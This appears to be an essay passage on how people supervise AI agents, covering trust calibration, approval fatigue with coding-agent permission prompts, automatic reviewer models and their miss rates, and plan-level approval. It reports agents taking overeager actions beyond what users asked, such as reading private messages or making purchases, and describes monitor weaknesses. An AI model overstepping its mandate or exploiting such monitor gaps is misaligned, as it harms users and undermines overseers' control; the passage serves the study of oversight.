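Researchers on automation call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguished misuse, in which people rely on automation where they shouldn't, from disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped. For simplicity, they treated reliance as switching the automation on or off, but they noted that it is often more gradual. The intermediate settings have become the main question with AI agents, which can propose, draft, act after approval or act alone.

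Calibrated trust is necessary but not sufficient for setting controls well. Two managers may each know that their agent gets 95% of its work right, but if one agent writes drafts and the other sends payments, the managers should check them very differently. Calibration gives the right value for f in the rule but doesn't determine the other three quantities.

Tomašev and colleagues also take account of those quantities. They draw on contingency theory, the view in organisational research that no structure is best everywhere, and conclude that oversight of an AI agent should change with the task. Fixed checkpoints work well in stable conditions. When conditions are uncertain, they prefer that the agent call in a human when it needs one. This approach is weak as long as models tend to be overconfident, because it depends on the agent noticing that it is in trouble.

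They also propose changing the task to suit the available checks. If nobody can verify a result precisely, the delegator should divide the task until a test or proof can check each part. This raises d and lowers k, which makes close control practical. But it doesn't ensure that the parts fit together. Each of Paolo's bookings can be correct even if two of them put the same speaker in different cities. For short, predictable tasks where little can go wrong, they expect a delegator to skip all these controls, because negotiating and monitoring would take more effort than the task is worth.

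A person who supervises many agents also runs out of attention. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this under "span of control", the limit on how many people a manager can oversee. If Ana has time for ten checks a day, she should weigh each one against the most useful check she would have to give up for it. She can do this by ranking the work by expected gain per minute of reading and starting from the top. If she adds more agents, she should leave unread some work that she would have read before, even if every agent is as reliable as ever.

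Matching autonomy to evidence and risk can be fairly concrete. Suppose Ana replaces Paolo with an AI agent and at first approves every booking. After 11 faultless bookings of refundable rooms, she can be 95% confident that the agent's fault rate for such rooms is below 25%, the threshold from the first table, and let it book them alone. For halls she would need the 1,800 faultless bookings, so in practice she will keep approving them. Both figures assume that she would have noticed any fault, that the bookings are independent, and that the agent works equally well when nobody checks its work.

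They also assume that the agent stays the same. Chen ties every result to a dated release of a model, since another release from the same company may behave differently. If the provider replaces the model behind Ana's agent, her record covers only the old model, so she should go back to reading some of the room bookings for a while, even though nothing has gone wrong.

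## How people supervise AI agents in practice

Ana learns something from a record of faultless bookings only if she reads each booking before approving it. The best data on whether people read what they approve come from coding agents, because software engineers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command, but they could switch on full auto-approval instead.

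### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

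Experienced users still control their agents, since they interrupt no less often, but they have changed when they get feedback and who has to start an intervention. An agent that needs approval waits for the user's decision before each action. A user who watches and interrupts lets actions go ahead and has to notice problems herself. This takes far fewer decisions, but she may be too late to stop an action that nobody can undo. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of what agents do through its public API.

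The rise in interruptions may partly reflect things other than more active supervision. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may work longer per turn, giving users more time to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the default settings steer newcomers towards approvals. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in four months, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people may be supervising less, as well as differently.

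Surveys by university researchers support both readings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 69% of whom said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who give agents more freedom make up for it with other safeguards. These developers also approved actions without close review more often. Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behavior.

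Wu and colleagues also found that how much freedom an agent gets depends much more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as writing documentation and handling security, explained only about 2%. The rule for when a check is worthwhile suggests that the activity should matter more, since a mistake in documentation usually does less harm than a security hole. However, the categories are broad, and the stakes vary a lot within each.

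Claude Code also limits its own role by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't show whether users are careless. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

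The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight.

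The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and none of their own files were at risk. A developer working on her own database might read more carefully, or less carefully if she had a deadline. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly anyway, which would explain part of the decline.

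Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session. One likely reason is that the prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. It gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, also gives the user the least information.

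People let doubtful actions through even when the requests are few and in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

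Some of the extra actions were welcome, and 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. People may have approved the extra actions because they wanted them, rather than because they weren't paying attention, so this group was not necessarily four times as alert as Anthropic's testers.

Another group in Yan's experiment first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the extra actions. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask for approval, which they usually gave. Seeing fewer prompts therefore doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the ones that remain. The comparison is a little uncertain because Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone.

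Developers know about some of these habits. About 48% of the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time. Developers who review code carefully are not much more careful when approving actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Reading the code carefully can't replace reading the request, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

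By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that people still see.

### Operators who stop watching

Engineers studied this problem long before there were coding agents. In *Trust in Automation: Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant like the one in Lee and Moray's study. The more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Monitoring less can be sensible when faults are rare, but operators who check too rarely won't notice when the automation starts performing worse.

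In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants do two tasks by hand while an automatic system watched over a simulated engine. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did much better when monitoring the system was their only task. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

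People who use coding agents are often in this position, because they delegate so that they can do something else meanwhile. The operators had to decide for themselves when to look, whereas users of coding agents must answer permission prompts. But they can do that by pressing a key without checking the action. OpenAI tried to ensure closer supervision of Operator, an agent that used a web browser. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, refused some high-risk tasks, and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Requiring supervision on such sites at least reserves people's attention for the places where mistakes do the most harm.

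People can remain selective about what they delegate as they gain experience with an agent. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six blind people who walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could speak to the people nearby or have the robot do it. On average, they left 48% of these requests to the robot in the first week and about 77% in each of the other two. Some explained that the robot's voice carried better in a noisy room, which is a reason to delegate that particular task rather than a sign of general trust. One man went from 0% to 57% and then down to 12.5%, because he preferred to act for himself unless the museum was loud or crowded.

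The robot also announced obstacles, 67 times in the first week and 140 times in the third. The participants acted on about 46% of these alerts in the first week, 39% in the second and 50% in the third, so they didn't start ignoring the alerts as the number grew. They became better at telling which ones needed a response. One woman, for example, learned to wait when the robot made small movements back and forth, because this meant it was still looking for a way round.

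Six people are too few to establish a trend, especially since the crowds and obstacles changed from week to week. Still, the contrast with permission prompts probably has something to do with what happens when the person does nothing. The robot often found its own way, and its user could feel through the handle whether it was moving. A coding agent waiting for permission stays stuck until its user answers, and approving is the quickest way to get it going again.

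### Having a third agent do the checking

If people check individual actions badly, they can have a third agent do the checking, which is one of the four arrangements Falcone and Castelfranchi describe. In August 2026, Anthropic made its reviewing model the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and teams. When the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions again.

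Three comparisons bear on how well this works:

| Study | What it measured | People approving | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | Dangerous commands stopped | 13.6% | 89% |
| Anthropic, flagged real sessions | Sessions with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Yan, simulated day | Actions beyond the request blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

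In the experiment with testers, the reviewer judged the same 1,053 commands as the people did, and session length did not affect its judgments. It stopped 937 commands, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. If the testers had caught the reviewer's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16 of them. A person who clicks through every prompt therefore adds almost nothing to the reviewer. A careful person might add a lot, and Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

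The experiment didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported that in a separate test on 10,000 real actions, an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that rate produces between four and five false blocks for every correct one. False blocks do little damage as long as the agent can try another route. But if every block interrupted the user, she would soon learn that most alarms are false and might stop reading them too.

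The comparison of real sessions avoids the experiment's artificial setting but has other weaknesses. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model rate the harm in each. Users had chosen whether to approve actions by hand, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the systems flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of automatically reviewed ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automatic ones, making the automatic rate higher instead of lower. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, so the figures are consistent with the tester experiment but can't confirm it.

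Yan's automatic reviewer flagged all seven actions that went too far, but it did no better than people because it could only refer those actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A reviewer that has to ask the delegator can't protect her from her own careless answers. Letting the reviewer block actions solves this, but then she has to trust its judgement of what she wants. Yan's reviewer might have blocked the call to the airport, which nearly everyone was happy with.

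The third agent should also reach its own conclusion. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic found that the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool outputs. But Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer, so they may miss the same problems. Someone has to check the reviewer occasionally, for instance by inserting a few dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers.

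### Checking plans instead of steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic's figures show that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users who reject so many plans are evidently reading them. The higher rate doesn't show that they catch proportionally more dangers, because a user may reject a harmless plan just to change a detail.

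A plan gives users more information than requests to approve each action separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that whether an action is acceptable can depend on information found elsewhere. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has just copied it, but could otherwise destroy the only copy. A plan can show the copying and the deletion together, and the user makes one decision instead of dozens.

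Plans also contain the decisions that users prefer to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Users can often spot a misunderstanding by reading the plan, but the plan may not show a risky command.

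*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people repair errors, but it didn't bring their trust into line with whether the result was correct. The paper suggests that plans that were plausible but wrong misled them. In some tasks, users' involvement made the plan worse.

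An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, although the display listed every step. In a later study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

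Adding checks during a task can catch such errors sooner. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place these checks to minimise the expected total time, including interruptions and the work people have to redo when they discover an error late. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. The experiment didn't compare intermediate checks with approval of a plan.

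Some users, however, don't want an agent to ask them questions during a run. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by users of OpenClaw, an agent for everyday tasks. These users were satisfied when they set limits before a run or reviewed the result afterwards, and annoyed when the agent asked about a step they had already approved. One user kept a single rule, that nothing goes out without a human's approval, which puts the check at the point where a mistake becomes hard to undo.

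An overeager agent can still take steps that aren't in an approved plan, so its steps have to be checked against the plan. An automatic reviewer suits this job because it can check every step without tiring, and the plan gives it a clearer standard than guessing what the user would want. Ana could approve a travel plan for the month, have a reviewer block any booking that departs from it, and read the contract for the non-refundable hall herself. She would then read two documents instead of 40 requests.
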